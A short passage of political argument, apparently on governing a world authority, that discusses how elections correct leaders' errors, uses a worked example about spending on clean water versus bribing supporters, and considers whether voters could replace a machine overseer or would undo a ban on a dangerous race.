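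A world republic could go further and let people compete for the overseer's job. Goldstein and Salib argue that elections help correct errors because voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing which policy is best. Elections also affect what leaders spend money on. Suppose a leader can spend 1,000 on clean water worth 3 to each of 1,000 residents, or divide the money among supporters. If the leader needs only 50 supporters, each can receive 20, so bribing them is more effective. If the leader needs 501, each would receive only about 2, so clean water wins more support.

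A machine that needs nobody's support would provide clean water only if its own goals led it to. Its designers could let voters replace it, but if voters could always do so, they would be the highest authority and the machine would be their agent. Elections also make some races harder to stop. If a government ends a race in time, voters bear the burdens of the ban but see no disaster that would justify it, so they may elect a rival who promises to lift it.
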